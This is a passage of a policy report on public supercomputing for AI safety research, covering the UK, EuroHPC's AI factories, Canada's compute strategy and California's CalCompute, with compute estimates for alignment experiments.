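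The Alignment Project depends more heavily on companies, however. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million, AWS is the main supplier of credits, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contribute. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to support research likely to embarrass it, though another funder could still pay for it. Restrictions on publication also vary by funder. There is no evidence that any company has used its position this way, and AISI's independent panel provides some protection.

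AISI has its own conflict of interest, because it evaluates frontier models and also raises grant money from companies that make them. The companies' involvement also has advantages. They can offer credits for closed models that no public machine can run, and Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, has argued that alignment needs independent teams testing different approaches. But alignment researchers who accept this help will sometimes have to criticise those companies.

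Time on AIRR would make grantees less dependent on donors. The public grant for running Isambard-AI lasts until December 2029, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description*. Under DSIT's roadmap, AISI can allocate its own capacity, so AISI could offer some of it openly to alignment researchers in Britain, though teams abroad would still need the cloud. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly output would cover about 24 training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*.

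## The EU's AI factories

Alignment researchers in Europe can also apply for free time on the EU's supercomputers. The UK takes part in the program, so British groups can apply there when only Gateway is open to them at home. The program's access rules contain little about safety, and its largest awards support European language models, although EU officials promote it as a way to lead the world in trustworthy AI.

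### Who does what

EuroHPC, which the EU set up in 2018, buys supercomputers jointly with the countries that host them and awards part of the computing time. Its board consists of the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members. By April 2026 it had bought 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 AI factories and 13 "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

An AI factory is a centre built around one of these supercomputers. Its staff help startups, smaller companies and researchers find data, adapt their code and learn to use the hardware. Most of the money goes on the machines. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership* (2024), the EU would normally pay up to €200 million towards each new or upgraded supercomputer, but at most €15 million over three years towards running a factory.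 An antenna offers similar support in a country without a factory and links local users to a supercomputer elsewhere.

A safety group would get its computing time from EuroHPC and its engineering help from an AI factory, but the factories' free, customised support is mainly for startups and smaller companies.

In 2026 the EU also gave EuroHPC the task of deploying gigafactories, which would combine public and private money. *The European Union's AI Factories*, a policy brief from the European think tank interface, says gigafactories would offer four times the compute of AI factories. EuroHPC expected the largest AI factories to have about 25,000 advanced chips each, which suggests about 100,000 for a gigafactory. The brief also urges the EU to design gigafactories around the needs of business users more than it did with AI factories. If the EU follows this advice, the extra chips may do little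 for academic safety research.

### The largest machines

JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, is the largest EuroHPC system in operation. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts its size at about 24,000 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses. The paper was written before the machine was complete, so the final number may differ slightly.

| System | Country | AI chips (approximate) | Speed at 64-bit precision |
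|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | 24,000 | 1 exaFLOPS |
| LUMI | Finland | 12,000 | 0.39 exaFLOPS |
| Leonardo | Italy | 14,000 | 0.25 exaFLOPS |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,500 | 0.18 exaFLOPS |

These speeds come from Bas and Acelas, and they understate how fast the machines can train AI models. JUPITER could reach about 24 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. It has more than four times as many chips as Isambard-AI, but only about an eighth as many as Colossus had in March 2025.

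Bas and Acelas, who work for an organisation that studies global catastrophic risks, concluded that EuroHPC was unlikely to help European companies train frontier models. American companies already had larger clusters, no single user could expect most of a EuroHPC machine, and the strongest European developers had private suppliers. They recommended using public machines for work that the market neglects. They argued that leading AI companies can pursue only a handful of safety projects, so public compute could support the more exploratory ones.

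### Routes for companies and for scientists

EuroHPC controls part of the time on each machine, and the host country allocates the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of EuroHPC's share to go to companies developing AI products and up to 25% to AI for science. Both figures are ceilings, so neither group has a guaranteed minimum.

The first four routes in the table are specifically for AI. The others are EuroHPC's general routes, which also serve physics, climate science and other fields.

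| Route | Main users | Size of award | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Startups and smaller companies | Small | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Startups and smaller companies | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Startups and smaller companies | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 12 months | Expert panel, with two deadlines a month |
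| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Scientists, public bodies, companies in EU-funded research | Fixed amount for each machine | 6 months | Peer review, with access within 1 month of a deadline |
| Benchmark | Scientists and companies | Fixed amount | 2 or 3 months | Access 2 weeks after a monthly deadline |
| Development | Scientists and companies | Fixed amount | 6 or 12 months | Access 2 weeks after a monthly deadline |
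| Regular | Scientists and companies | Large | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | Scientists and companies | Very large | 12 months | 6 months |

Companies have by far the quickest routes. A startup that wants to test a newly released model can get approval for up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. That is five times the maximum Gateway award. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, the three industrial routes are free for startups and smaller companies, and other companies can pay for what they use.

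University safety researchers can't use any of these three routes, including Playground with its two-day decisions, because EuroHPC JU restricts all three to industry applicants. Their fastest options are Benchmark access, for testing how well a program runs on a particular machine, and Development access, for writing and improving code. Either could help a group prepare a larger application, but EuroHPC JU does not intend them for full experiments.

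The AI for Science route is probably an alignment group's best option for a full experiment. EuroHPC JU says the route focuses on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", machine learning and foundation models, including large language models. Interpretability research on a language model should fit this description better than it fitted the UK's calls for fusion and materials science. However, EuroHPC intends the route for projects that use AI models "as part of their research workflow". This may be an obstacle for an alignment team, which studies the model itself, so it would be wise to explain the scientific question clearly. The last deadline of 2026 is 11 December.

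Six months is short for a project that must train several models and then work out why they behave differently. Regular and Extreme Scale access last a year, but their reviews take four and six months respectively, which is too slow for evaluating a newly released model.

Non-profit safety organisations also appear to be eligible for scientific access. The AI for Science route is open to research institutes whether or not they have public funding. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, any European organisation can apply for computing time for open science research. The open science condition would suit a non-profit that publishes its interpretability work but, as at NAIRR, is awkward for one that tests dangerous capabilities.

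Applicants generally need to be in an EU country or in one that takes part in the relevant EU programs. Eligible countries for EuroHPC's older machines include the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Israel. An American non-profit would need a European partner. Users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report. These requirements should not be a problem for a safety group.

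### A pass mark and a queue

Under EuroHPC JU's (2024) rules for an earlier version of the AI for Science route, reviewers scored proposals out of five on each of three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. To pass, a proposal needed at least three points on each and ten in total.

EuroHPC then gave time to the successful proposals in order of arrival until the hours available for that deadline ran out. The current call uses the same criteria and still allocates time in order of arrival, so an outstanding proposal that arrives late can lose to an adequate one that arrived earlier.

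EuroHPC's selection system probably helps safety researchers. An interpretability proposal needs to reach the pass mark for scientific quality and arrive early, whereas in the UK's open access call it had to outscore work that fitted the government's priorities more closely. But the system also prevents EuroHPC from favouring an especially important safety project, because a proposal gains nothing from scoring far above the pass mark.

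Projects that already have EU research funding skip the scientific review and get priority. This helps some safety research, since the EU funds projects on trustworthy AI. HaDEA (2026), the EU agency that manages part of this funding, describes one called HumAIne, which develops methods for people and AI systems to work together and deals partly with interpretability. A project on crop yields with the same kind of grant would get the same priority, however. New alignment groups seldom have EU grants, so they have to wait behind all such projects.

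EuroHPC also gives automatic approval and priority on its industrial routes to certain companies that have won awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds startups. A safety company could benefit if it had already won such an award for something else.

### Where "trustworthy" counts

The title of the EU's 2024 regulation on AI factories includes the aim of boosting "European leadership in trustworthy artificial intelligence". EuroHPC used nearly the same words in the headline of its invitation to countries to host the factories. Neither the regulation nor the invitation set aside computing time for safety research.

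The word "safety" does not appear in the three scoring criteria for scientific projects. Reviewers might well credit safety research for its impact, but they could do the same for a better weather model. The AI for Science call lists "ethical" AI as a focus, but it doesn't have a separate score either.

AI safety is also missing from the Commission's list of sectors that the factories are meant to serve. The list, which IO+'s *Seven new AI factories across the continent* reproduces, includes health, manufacturing, climate, finance, farming, education, space and cybersecurity. A team that studies attacks on AI models could fit under cybersecurity, but one that studies deceptive behaviour would have more trouble fitting into any of the listed sectors.

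Individual factories use "trustworthy" in a similar way. Spain's 1HealthAI, one of six new factories that EuroHPC JU (2025) announced that October, promises trustworthy AI for human, animal and environmental health. It plans a platform for testing AI models, which may produce useful work on reliability. This would be safety work in the broad sense, because its purpose is to make medical and environmental products dependable.

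In other EuroHPC documents, trustworthiness mostly means obeying EU law. In April 2026 EuroHPC opened a €25 million call to improve cooperation between the factories and said it would "promote trustworthiness and compliance". The money is for common service standards, links between data centres and a European source of web data. These could make it easier to train models on lawfully collected data, but the call does not fund research on how to control a model.

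Some applicants have made compliance with the EU's AI Act part of their case for compute. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* describes an award of 300,000 node-hours on Leonardo for an Italian and multilingual language model that would comply with the act. The act imposes safety duties, especially on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must test for serious risks and reduce them. But companies that sell such models in the EU have these duties with or without public compute, and a project that complies doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to make models safer.

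Two proposals would go further. In *Sanctuaries or Cathedrals*, Renda (2025) considers whether the EU should give the factories dedicated research tracks on AI trustworthiness. Bas and Acelas suggested a fund of computing time for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The office could use the time to evaluate frontier systems or give it to outside researchers. This would resemble AISI's dedicated track on AIRR. None of the EuroHPC routes that IT4Innovations lists for 2026 is reserved for the AI Office or for safety research.

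Bas and Acelas also wanted EuroHPC to lower the minimum size of AI projects so that more people could do trustworthy AI research. EuroHPC introduced small, simple awards in 2025 with Playground, but limited them to industry, which left out many of the researchers Bas and Acelas had in mind.

### Safety projects on the award list

Unlike AIRR, EuroHPC publishes an easily searchable list of the projects it supports. The list has 475 projects, from every field that uses supercomputers, with a short description of each. Among 150 of these entries, roughly 70 concern AI, and most of the rest are in fields such as particle physics and fluid dynamics.

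Four of the 150 projects appear from their short descriptions to be safety work in the broad sense. One team is developing robust AI for small devices, another is testing whether medical-imaging models remain reliable in clinics, and a third is training robots to avoid unsafe actions. The fourth project, SafeLMM, aims to build a model that works with text and other media and meets ethical and legal standards.

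Two others are uncertain. One is a language model whose design is supposed to make its answers explainable, and the other is the model built to comply with the AI Act.

| 150 entries from the award list | Number | Share of the roughly 70 AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work, narrow sense | 0 or 1 | 0% to 1% |
| Safety work, broad sense | 4 to 6 | 6% to 9% |

The explainable language model is the uncertain case in the narrow row. According to EuroHPC JU's *Scaling Laws for Energy-Based Language Models*, its developers received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo. The model would produce a confidence score with each answer, so nobody would have to estimate its confidence afterwards. The developers present this partly as a way for businesses to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The score could help with oversight if it works, but it wouldn't show how the model reached its answer.

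The remaining 325 entries could easily change such small numbers. Those entries include at least one clear case of safety work in the narrow sense, an interpretability project at the Athena Research Center in Greece.

Searching for the word "alignment" would give a misleading count of safety projects. EuroHPC JU's *Scaling LLM Alignment for Low Resource Languages* describes an award of 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5. The team wants to teach existing models to follow instructions in languages with few training examples. It plans to train a model on ordinary text in the new language and on English instructions at the same time, so it would not need to translate the instructions. This is alignment in the sense of getting a model to do what its users ask, but the main benefit is a more capable model for more people. Another project on the list uses "alignment" to mean matching images with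 text.

The Greek project is much closer to what safety researchers usually mean by interpretability. Georgios Paraskevopoulos and his team received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo for the year to May 2026. They set out to repeat and extend work Anthropic published in 2025 that traced the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer. EuroHPC JU's *Explainable Internal Representations* gives the plan but no results.

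Anthropic studied language, whereas the Greek team chose open-weight models that also process images, such as Qwen-VL and Gemma. The team wanted to know whether such models handle language, vision and sound in separate places, much as the human brain has areas that specialise in speech or sight. The tests would use standard datasets, including one that pairs images with sounds. If a model does separate these functions, researchers would have a better idea of where to look when it misreads an image or ignores an instruction. The project summary doesn't mention deception or loss of control, so the project's value for alignment would come from better tools.

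Leonardo has four GPUs in each node, so the award came to 200,000 GPU-hours, as many as 20 full Gateway awards. Leonardo's chips are a generation older than Isambard-AI's, so each GPU-hour provides less computing power. The award was still large for academic interpretability research, and it shows that EuroHPC's reviewers will support such work at this scale.

The robot project, SAFER-CoT, is safety work in the broad sense. Angela Schoellig of the Technical University of Munich received 23,000 node-hours on LUMI, or about 92,000 GPU-hours, for six months from February 2026. According to EuroHPC JU's *SAFER-CoT*, the team first generates many demonstrations of safe and deliberately unsafe robot behavior. AI models that understand video then write explanations of what is safe or dangerous at each moment.

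The team uses these explanations to train models that control robots. Before the robot moves, its model is meant to write out its reasoning, including any danger it expects, and then choose a safer action. The researchers plan to release their data, models and software. Their collection of unsafe examples could help others test whether a model's written reasoning reliably predicts what it will do next. That question arises both in preventing robots from injuring people and in keeping control of highly capable AI systems, though the two problems are different.

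These awards are small compared with those for new European models. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open language models for all the official EU languages, received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four machines, about 50 times the Greek award. The project got them through "strategic access", which is separate from the ordinary calls.

EuroHPC JU's *ALETHEIA* lists 3 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 for a project that combines large models with ideas from human psychology. That would be about 30% of what the machine's GPU nodes could supply in a year, so the figure may be in GPU-hours. Even then, the allocation would be 15 times the Greek award.

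European plans for larger models include a little safety work. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, EuroTPC will coordinate Europe's part in an international effort to build very large open models. Its working-group topics include safety assessment, model design and training efficiency. EuroTPC will also set up advisory boards with experts from the AI factories, who could bring safety methods back to the factories' users.

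### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

On 13 February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the EU's largest recent prize for a single AI developer. They wanted a European model with at least 400 billion parameters that could outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

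On JUPITER alone, 2.5% would be 600 chips for a year, or about 5.3 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC has other machines, so the full prize could be considerably larger.

An earlier competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge, had called for models with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. One of its winners, Multiverse Computing, planned to use quantum-inspired methods to train a language model faster and with less data.

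Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026), from the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, gives the conditions for the new competition:

- A company established and controlled in the EU had to lead the project, though universities could join as partners.
- Applicants needed experience of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters.
- They also needed expertise in every official EU language.
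- The model had to have a modular design, such as a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.
- The developers had to comply with the AI Act and release the model's weights and architecture.

A university alignment group could therefore take part only by joining a company's bid. Compliance with the AI Act was the only condition related to safety. The published conditions didn't require the winner to spend any of its compute on alignment or to give outside evaluators access before release. The Commission mentioned fostering a "trustworthy and human-centric" AI ecosystem only as an expected benefit of the challenge.

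On 19 June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) presents it as proof that Europe has the talent and infrastructure to build advanced AI. Meta had released an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters almost two years earlier, so size alone will not put EUROPA's model at the frontier.

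EUROPA could still help safety researchers, who could download the finished model and study its internal workings. They would learn more if the consortium also released its training data and checkpoints, but apart from a general mention of open science, the published conditions name only the weights and architecture.

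## Newer plans in Canada and California

Canada and California each combined plans for public compute with AI safety measures. On 7 April 2024, Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, promised C$2 billion for AI computing and a new institute to study the technology's risks (The Logic, 2024). In 2025, California included a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, in a law regulating developers of frontier models. Canada now has far more public compute than it did in 2024, but apparently none of it is reserved for safety research. California's law mentions safe AI as a purpose of CalCompute, but the state has not built the cluster.

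### Canada's compute strategy

The C$2 billion covers five years from 2024–25. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) divides the strategy into three parts: attracting private investment in data centres, building public supercomputers, and an AI Compute Access Fund that helps pay for commercial computing. The public part includes C$200 million to expand existing machines quickly. Of this, C$85 million goes to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which provides the national research clusters, and C$60 million to the country's AI institutes.

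The largest public project is a new supercomputer. The government invited applications to build it in April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* offers about C$890 million over seven years to build and run the machine. At C$1.85 to the pound, that is about £480 million, roughly twice what Isambard-AI cost, though the Canadian figure also includes operating costs. Applications closed on 1 June, and the government does not appear to have named a winner.

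Applicants had to show how they would increase capacity, deliver it quickly, leave room for growth, keep the system under Canadian control and benefit the economy. Safety was not a priority, but these criteria are for choosing who builds the machine, not which research projects will use it. The department wants the new service to fit in with existing systems for allocating public compute where relevant, so the Alliance's current rules are the best available guide to how safety researchers will fare.

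Much of the other money is for companies. In 2024 the government said the Access Fund would pay for computing for both companies and scientists, but the national AI strategy of June 2026 describes it as a way to help smaller businesses. *Ottawa's AI compute fund now favours Canadian-owned clouds* (Potter, 2026) reports that the government added C$700 million in November 2026, bringing the fund to C$1 billion. *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the fund now covers 80% of the cost of computing bought from a "sovereign" provider. The first call is for health and life sciences, so a company that tests medical AI might qualify, but one that monitors AI agents for banks probably wouldn't.

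The 2026 budget also promised to use tools such as financial guarantees to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of computing. That would be a large addition, since *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) puts Canada's existing AI data centre capacity at 300 megawatts. University safety researchers would not benefit directly.

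Safety researchers in Canada may gain more from the country's plan to join the European supercomputer program, which McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. If Canadians get the same terms as British researchers, an interpretability team in Montreal could apply to EuroHPC's AI for Science route.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

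The institute supports outside research through CIFAR, which also handles Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project. The National Research Council carries out government-directed projects. Canada is also a founding member of an international network of such institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name, according to the Government of Canada's *International Engagement on Artificial Intelligence*.

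*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, June 2026) commits C$50 million to expand the institute's work on tracking risks, technical research and evaluating models. This is part of more than C$200 million for the institute and three national AI institutes, Mila, Amii and Vector (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

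The strategy puts the safety institute under its first pillar, protecting Canadians, and the supercomputer under its fourth, sovereignty. The commitment to the institute does not mention compute, and the commitment to build the supercomputer includes access for researchers and smaller companies but does not mention safety. The government could still connect the two when it writes the access rules, but it has not publicly promised to.

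Safety researchers with CIFAR grants do not appear to have reserved time on the national clusters either. The Alliance's general competition has no safety stream, and its published criteria give these grantees no preference, so those who need a large, guaranteed amount of GPU time would have to compete with everyone else. Those at Mila, Amii or Vector may have another option, because these institutes received their own compute funding. Others could rent cloud computing if their grants allow it.

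### How the general competition works

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada awards large amounts of computing time once a year. Only faculty members can lead applications, according to its *RAC application guide*, so an independent safety nonprofit would need a university partner.

Staff check whether each request is technically reasonable, and volunteer academics score the project on its scientific excellence, its feasibility, how well the resources suit its goals, and how efficiently the team is likely to use them. The academics sit on ten committees organised by discipline. An alignment project would probably go to the computer science and mathematics committee, whose members should be better able to judge it than the fusion or drug discovery specialists who might have reviewed it in the UK's open access call. Applicants also don't have to show that their work serves a government priority.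 A good interpretability proposal could therefore do well without any special treatment for safety.

New groups still face some disadvantages. When the Alliance decides how much GPU time to award, it considers the score, evidence of previous GPU use, and the size of the group. A small team that has just moved into alignment from mathematics might get little time even if its idea is strong.

The Alliance measures GPU time in reference units, which give faster chips more weight. An H100 counts as 12.2 units. The latest published totals come from the 2025 round, described by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025):

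| GPU time, in reference units for one year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of request awarded | 21% | 31% |

Capacity in 2025 was equivalent to about 1,600 H100s, somewhat more than the 1,360 newest chips available through NAIRR but less than a third of Isambard-AI. The Alliance tripled its capacity in a year, but the share of requested time it awarded rose by only ten percentage points, partly because requests nearly doubled.

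The 31% is a share of hours, not applicants, so many teams may have received part of what they asked for. It may also exaggerate the shortage, because the Alliance reports that most applicants overestimate their GPU needs and leave some of their time unused. CPU time was much easier to get, with 84% of requests met, but it is of little use for training language models.

The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity through the competition, where requests must be for at least 25 units for a year, or about two H100s running continuously. Anyone with an account can use spare capacity, but with no guarantee of how much they will get. This suits a safety group that runs many short experiments and can wait in a queue better than one that has a deadline for a long training run.

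Actual awards can be smaller. A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026) describes a one-year award of 10 units, less than one H100, to study the welfare of dairy cows and poultry. Alignment researchers compete with projects like this one for the same machines, and the rules give neither priority.

A federal agreement worth C$83.6 million pays the Alliance to expand AI computing until March 2028, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The Alliance planned to spend up to C$40 million of its budget in 2025–26 on dedicated AI clusters, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*. These clusters are for AI research in general.

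The annual timetable is a problem for urgent work. Applications for the latest round closed on 3 November 2026, according to SHARCNET's *Press Releases*. If the Alliance keeps to its usual schedule, a group that missed the deadline will wait until autumn 2027 to apply and spring 2028 to start.

### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly regulates AI companies. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. CalCompute is a separate part of the law, which gives the cluster no role in checking whether companies comply. The Legislature passed almost the same CalCompute provisions in 2024 as part of Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

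The law calls for a consortium to design a public cloud computing cluster that helps people build and use AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". To do this, the cluster must at least support research and innovation that benefits the public and give more people access to computing.

CalCompute's purpose of developing safe AI is a weaker commitment to safety research than it may seem. A hospital that trains a reliable diagnostic model is developing safe AI, so it could fit that purpose as well as a team studying deception in language models. The law doesn't mention alignment or interpretability in connection with CalCompute, or reserve computing time for either.

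Officials have also described CalCompute's purpose in different ways. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in an analysis that the cluster would support "AI research and safety testing". When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) listed CalCompute under "Innovation" and the reporting of dangerous incidents under "Safety".

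The consortium is to have 14 unpaid members:

| Members | Number | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, research institutions and national laboratories | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Technology and AI experts | 4 | Secretary of Government Operations |
| Labour organisations | 3 | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | 3 | Senate Rules Committee |

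No seat is specifically for a safety researcher, though one could qualify as an academic or an AI expert.

The law sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the consortium's report to the Legislature. The report must cover:

- the computing infrastructure California already has
- the cost of CalCompute and possible sources of money
- how to govern and run it
- who may use it, and how to select users and projects
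- the state's technology workforce
- any proposed partnerships with companies or other outside organisations
- how to make use of existing public employees

The selection rules matter most for safety research. The consortium could recommend a safety track, quick access for evaluators or a fixed share of computing time. It could instead recommend open competition across all fields, which would leave safety researchers in about the same position as in Canada. The consortium dissolves once it submits the report, so it could not defend its recommendations afterward.

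The law also requires CalCompute to include a fully owned and hosted platform, with staff to run it and help users, so donated cloud credits alone would not be enough. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

### What California has built so far

None of these provisions takes effect until the Legislature provides money for them. The bill did not include any.

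In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, said the Legislature had appropriated no money. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from that April, lists three items for the Government Operations Agency, which is supposed to house the consortium: education grants, a civil rights office and an education council. Its item on Senate Bill 53 is for the Department of Technology, which has separate duties under the law.

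There is no clear evidence that CalCompute has received money since. By August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, still listed the January deadline but no report. Without an appropriation, the state cannot form the consortium and the deadline has no legal force. The state does not appear to have published a framework or bought any chips for CalCompute.

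A private nonprofit, also named CalCompute but not part of the state government, has started writing its own report and has sought about $13,700 from donors. Of that, $10,000 is for renting compute, partly to test how well open-weight models resist misuse. At an illustrative $4 per H100-hour, this would buy 2,500 GPU-hours, a quarter of a full Gateway award. The group's research may be useful to legislators, but it would not be the consortium's report.

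Some California colleges are setting up their own data centres without waiting for CalCompute, according to *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026). The colleges are also designing AI products to rival ChatGPT, and the University of California and the community colleges are discussing whether to expand such work. Safety researchers in the state can also apply for time through NAIRR, including on the San Diego Supercomputer Center's machines. The public compute available to them therefore comes from programs other than CalCompute, the one described in California's safety law.

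### A purpose without machines, and machines without a purpose

Canada's approach currently does more for safety research than California's CalCompute, which provides no GPU time. If 1% of the GPU time awarded in Canada in 2025 went to safety work in the narrow sense, that would be about 98,000 H100-hours, nearly five times what one full training run took in *Alignment Pretraining*.

If California funds the CalCompute cluster, safety researchers could cite the law's stated purpose when they request time on it. Changing that purpose would take a new law, whereas NSF dropped safety as NAIRR's main theme after a single call. However, "safe" is only one of four adjectives in the law, and almost any carefully run AI project could claim to meet it.

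Canada could also fill the gap in its program more easily, because the Alliance could add a safety stream to its next competition without buying any chips. The Alliance values one reference unit for a year at C$1,167, so 5% of its 2025 GPU capacity would be worth about C$1.1 million a year, which is small compared with the C$50 million promised to the safety institute. Other researchers would lose that time and would probably object, since the competition already turns down more than two thirds of the GPU time requested.

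## Which safety experiments fit on public machines

Most alignment experiments need far less compute than training a frontier model, and many would fit in an ordinary public award. A few would occupy much of a national supercomputer for weeks or months. Others depend on access to a company's closed models, which a compute award doesn't provide. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP helps tell these cases apart.

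### From GPU-hours to FLOP

The compute in a training run follows from a short formula:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision for H100-class chips, which include the GH200 chips in Isambard-AI and JUPITER. At 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour gives 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

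| GPU-hours | Example | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Largest Gateway award | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 150,000 | Largest Innovator award | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| 1 million | Largest Sovereign AI award | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 47.7 million | All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.8 × 10^25 |
| 210 million | All of JUPITER for a year | 3.0 × 10^26 |

A second formula estimates the compute needed for training, which is about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A full Gateway award could therefore train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 340 billion tokens. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only the active ones.

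Older chips do much less computation per hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the A100's peak as 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, less than a third of the H100's. If Leonardo's chips match a standard A100, the Greek interpretability project's 200,000 GPU-hours equal about 63,000 hours on an H100.

The same adjustment lowers the estimate for NAIRR's first round of awards. CSET put the round at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than a single award of a million H100-hours.

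### How much utilisation matters

Large training runs rarely do much better than 40%. Chips wait for data from storage and for other chips to finish their share, and these delays tend to grow with the size of the job. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. The Beam team reached 21% on newer B300 chips when training ran steadily, but averaged 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart.

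*EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours for 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At the table's rate, that many GPU-hours would give six times as much compute, though older chips could explain part of the difference.

The next table shows how long a whole machine would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP, with no other users and no breakdowns.

| Utilisation | FLOP per GPU-hour | Isambard-AI | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
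| 40% | 1.4 × 10^18 | 537 days | 122 days |
| 30% | 1.1 × 10^18 | 716 days | 163 days |
| 20% | 7.1 × 10^17 | 1,074 days | 244 days |
| 10% | 3.6 × 10^17 | 2,148 days | 488 days |

For public machines, 30% utilisation is probably the best guide. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They used about 20,000 H100-hours, so their utilisation was about 32%. Utilisation for the Swiss model Apertus, which has ten times as many parameters, works out at about 31%.

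No current NAIRR machine comes close to the scale needed for 10^26 FLOP. Vista, the one with the most H100-class chips, would need 13 years even at 40% utilization.

### The frontier and the research behind it

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there points out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

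Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that run would occupy all of JUPITER for 20 months or all of Isambard-AI for more than seven years. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a public machine of fixed size falls behind quickly.

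These outside figures are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 "speculative", and Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its training compute.

If frontier models need less compute than people thought, public machines are closer to the frontier in raw FLOP than they seemed. Anthropic has argued since June that regulation should cover models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, because a 10^26 threshold can miss capable ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply 10^25 FLOP in 54 days and JUPITER in 12.

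But a university team that used 10^25 FLOP would not get a model as capable as Claude. Anthropic attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Neither they nor universities can see its methods, so safety researchers can't reproduce the behaviour of the most capable models even when they have the compute.

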